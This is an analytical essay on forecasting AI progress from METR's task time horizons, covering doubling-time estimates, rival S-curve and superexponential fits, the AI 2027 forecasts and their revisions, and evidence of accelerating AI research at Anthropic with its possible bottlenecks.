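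Growth is now much slower than a hyperbolic trend would have implied. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The last two estimates are centered roughly ten months apart. If the doubling time had kept falling by 50 days every ten months, it would have been about 40 days by November 2026 and would reach zero in the summer of 2027. The measured doubling time was nearly three times the projected 40 days.

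Neither comparison is decisive. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, and that uncertainty alone allows a doubling time anywhere from 76 to 182 days in the second interval. A doubling time of 182 days would mean that growth on the revised tasks did not speed up. The 3.6-month figure also averages over models released at different times, so it might not reflect a recent change.

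The arrival of reasoning models could plausibly explain a switch around the start of 2025. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem step by step, largely with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and so works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find the same acceleration on a fourth, a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, but that comparison had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

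If reinforcement learning caused the faster growth, some of the gain may be temporary. Developers could increase the computing power used for this training very quickly while it was a small share of their total. Once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total.

### What an hour of human time measures

The trend also depends on how well human working time measures a task's difficulty for an AI model. METR's equation assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the task's length, $t$, doubles. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing $\log_2t$ with a flexible curve fitted to the data.

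The curve was nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. Within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The new curve predicted success on held-out tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 measures tested.

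This does not explain the acceleration, because the leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and growth was fastest after that. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI model without converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched METR's original trend, and the two researchers say they do not challenge its exponential growth.

Their result is more troubling for future measurements, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising with length at the same rate for tasks much longer than a day. If it levels off again, the time horizon will rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. If it rises more steeply, steady improvement will look like a plateau.

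One reason to expect the first of these, according to Cotra, is that very few tasks inherently take a year. People can divide most large software projects into pieces that take days or weeks, so an AI system that reliably completed 80-hour tasks and managed the division well could work on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole. If it did work, the horizon could become infinite harmlessly, just as the time between failures does when a system stops making mistakes.

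Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for the small number of human attempts, failed attempts and tasks that no human tester completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

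The doubling time is more stable because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, those tasks would appear too short, and the true growth would be faster than the published figure. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

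### The S-curve that put the peak of growth in June 2025

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as an exponential. They used the 15 models that had set records, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best-fitting S-curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, so its monthly growth had already peaked.

They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the fitted and measured horizons.

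| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two S-curves, for basic ability and reasoning | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two flexible curves | 512 |
| Two exponentials | 2,875 |

With horizons measured in minutes, the single S-curve missed by about 5 minutes on average and METR's exponential by about 18. But the comparison favors the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimize this error. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Without the logarithm, a 20 percent miss on a three-hour horizon counts about 1,300 times as much as a 20 percent miss on a five-minute one, so the score depends almost entirely on the last few models. The S-curve also has one more parameter than the exponential, and the researchers tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

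Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

Later models soon passed the ceiling of the single S-curve, which is twice its level at the June 2025 inflection point. The record models before and after that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling was between three and four hours. Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the data, had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same tasks, though with a wide margin of error. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, even the bottom of the 95 percent interval was above the ceiling. Scott Alexander counts this forecast among the plateaus that people have predicted too early.

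The version with two S-curves was harder to test. It put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and predicted a plateau after that. METR's old seven-month doubling trend, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives about 9.5 hours for November 2026. The 27 hours measured on harder tasks was nearly three times that, so both forecasts were too low.

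Progress since the researchers' data ended does not refute their more general claim that progress will level off unless developers find new breakthroughs. It shows either that reasoning had further to go than they estimated or that something else has begun to contribute.

### The superexponential forecast in *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast of faster-than-exponential growth is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the superexponential version of its timelines model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes four and a half months from the spring of 2025, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028.

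The blogger titotal criticized the model in June 2025 because its result depended so little on how capable AI was at the start. Since each doubling takes less time than the last, a lower starting point delays the result only slightly. Suppose that an AI able to replace human programmers needs a horizon 16 doublings longer than today's. With the figures above, that AI would arrive after 37 months. If today's horizon were a thousand times shorter, 26 doublings would be needed, but they would take only about five months longer. With a constant doubling time, the same change would add almost four years. Titotal also argued that the forecasters had given too little reason for choosing this curve.

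The early data did not follow the curve either. The chart accompanying *AI 2027* showed the horizon at 80 percent success reaching four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes that August, and doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to about an hour by December. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026.

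The forecasters have since changed their method and their dates. In December 2025 they published a new model that linked time horizons to the computing power and better algorithms behind an AI system. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's middle estimate for its arrival was then late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that date to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had cut the estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon required at 80 percent success from three years of work to one.

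By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had come to doubt time horizons as a basis for forecasting. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that no one knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which can change the forecast enormously. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

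In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, which is again close to their original scenario. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They changed their forecast mainly because of METR's estimate of research speed at Anthropic, rather than a new fit to time horizons, so its reliability depends on that estimate.

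### Why a bubble model needs more data

Runchey has proposed fitting the LPPLS model, the formula for bubbles with ever faster oscillations, to METR's time horizons. The formula has seven parameters, but METR's revised data set for January 2026 included only 11 record-setting AI models. Those models came out about three months apart, so the series cannot show oscillations shorter than about six months. The short oscillations just before the critical time would locate it best.

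The measurement errors are also too large to detect oscillations. The interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from about half the central estimate to more than twice it, and real oscillations could easily be smaller than that. Even a good fit would be unexplained, because time horizons are not traded in a market.

### Research speed at Anthropic

A feedback loop should be visible in the speed of AI research before it changes a long-run trend. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It concluded that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about twice as fast as before.

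The estimate uses an internal index, AECI, which combines scores from many tests, most of which have checkable answers. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the index rose by about 15 points per year before October 2025 and about 29 per year afterward. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about test difficulty gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up comes from AI, but it considers this figure very uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. If the figure is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 (0.8 × 0.9) of the extra 0.9 in speed, which alone would make research about 1.7 times as fast as at the old rate. Lifland and his co-authors calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

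Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed evidence includes the reasons for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

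The published points also fit more than one explanation. If only public models are counted, a single jump at Mythos, a larger type of Claude model, could explain the gain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule this out. However, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots the chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. Only the steeper slope could continue, so this combination would mean less lasting acceleration than METR's main estimate.

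The index and the time horizons also show progress speeding up at different times. METR compares Anthropic's recent speed with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, much of which came after time horizons had begun to grow faster. If each point on the index always matched the same percentage increase in the time horizon, doubling the speed in October 2025 should have cut the doubling time from about 115 days to about 60, but the November report gives 110 days for public models from several companies.

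The difference may exist because Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, because much of it comes from Anthropic's unreleased models, or because the harder tasks are not comparable with the index. The strongest evidence of a second acceleration so far comes from one company and has not clearly appeared in the public trend.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Once research runs twice as fast, it could stay at that speed or keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes these possibilities by dividing the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. With computing power held constant, progress accelerates indefinitely only if an increase in AI capability leads, through all three stages, to a larger increase.

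Davidson considers the first stage much stronger than before, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in useful labor. The third stage also looks somewhat stronger, because reinforcement learning has made some progress easier than expected. The conclusion holds even if AI did not cause the speed-up, because the same research effort must then be achieving more than it used to.

The middle stage has changed least. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and extra labor cannot replace all of it. If a fraction $w$ of a research project's time goes to experiments that AI cannot speed up, AI labor can make the project at most $1/w$ times as fast. The speed-up of 1.7 in the new evidence therefore rules out values of $w$ above 59 percent. If $w$ is 30 percent, research can still accelerate until it reaches 3.3 times the old rate.

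Davidson therefore sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. The doubled speed contradicts some economists' prediction that compute would hold research back almost immediately, but it is weak evidence about whether a bottleneck would appear at three or five times the old speed.

### Which limit could slow the trend first

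Compute for experiments is the most direct limit on the measured trend. Mowshowitz's summary of METR's findings reports no sign of a bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further, though Anthropic removed the detailed analysis. Some algorithms show their benefits only in very large training runs. If much future progress depends on such algorithms, AI researchers could not find them by running more small experiments on the same chips. Slower spending on data centers would then slow research as well as training.

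A lack of checkable answers already limits what AI can do, but METR's time horizon barely reflects this limit because it uses tasks with answers that a computer can score. In one of METR's newer tests, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

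Tests on ordinary work show a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons at 80 percent success with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap with OpenAI's widened between June and October 2026. Part of the gap may come from the 80 percent threshold. If more than a fifth of a company's tasks are impossible for anyone with the information given, no model can reach 80 percent. Anthropic's models may also be further ahead on real work, but the company has not published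 comparable data.

The gap matters for the feedback loop because research includes both kinds of work. AI can already speed up writing code and running experiments. Choosing what to investigate is harder to check, and it would take up a growing share of researchers' time as the other work got faster. The time horizon could therefore keep doubling every few months while research stopped accelerating.

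Training time limits the loop in a different way, by setting a minimum length for each pass. This restricts how much a trend that doubles every 3.6 months can speed up, but it would not stop the trend. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, but a new release need not be a full pass, since developers can keep improving a model they have already trained. If a full pass takes six months, there has been time for only two in the year since Anthropic's research sped up, which is too few to show whether each pass strengthens the next.
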